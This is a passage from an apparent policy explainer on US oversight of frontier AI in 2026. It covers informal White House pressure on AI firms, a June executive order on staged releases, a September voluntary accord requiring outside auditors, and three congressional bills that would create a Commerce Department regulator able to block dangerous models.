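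Informal pressure also predated the order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's intervention over Mythos. The government's leverage was that a refusal would further damage a poor relationship. Dean Ball was already calling this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The order made some difference to the OpenAI case. The two White House offices made their request while the administration was building the framework, and OpenAI cited that unfinished work to justify agreeing. The order had also made a staged release, with trusted partners going first, seem normal for a powerful model. Without the order, officials would have had to explain why OpenAI should wait and for what.

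David Sacks was therefore right that voluntary review could become mandatory, but mostly wrong about the cause. The compulsion came from export controls, which neither he nor the drafters of the no-licensing clause had addressed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* identifies the underlying gap as the lack of a clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. It recommends that the administration start to fill this gap through executive action, but warns that a later president could undo such measures as easily as this one made them.

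### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. In *What's In A Name?*, the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term, without changing the legal definition of AI.

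The first firm deadlines came on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

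The June order has officials look at one model at a time, shortly before its release, while the accord lets outside auditors look at how a company behaves all year round. That includes how the company uses and guards models it has not released, which the order barely covers. The accord is closer to the system of certified auditors that Ball proposed in June.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may start without knowing what to check. The accord, like the order, is voluntary. A company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, though breaking its promise to the president might hurt it politically.

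### Three proposals in Congress

Both Anthropic and its critics wanted Congress to legislate. In its statement of 12 June, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it did so under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner wanted Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government disclosed what it had done and that the courts and Congress could overrule it.

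By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which has become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This full licensing requirement goes furthest on the question that divided the White House in May, and is much the same as what Steve Bannon and his fellow signatories had asked Trump for. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is less strict. It would let a regulator stop a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for companies to meet beforehand.

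The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before anyone planned to release it. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions, and the government could require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

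All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. Trump has spent a year trying to get rid of such laws and could veto a bill that keeps them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
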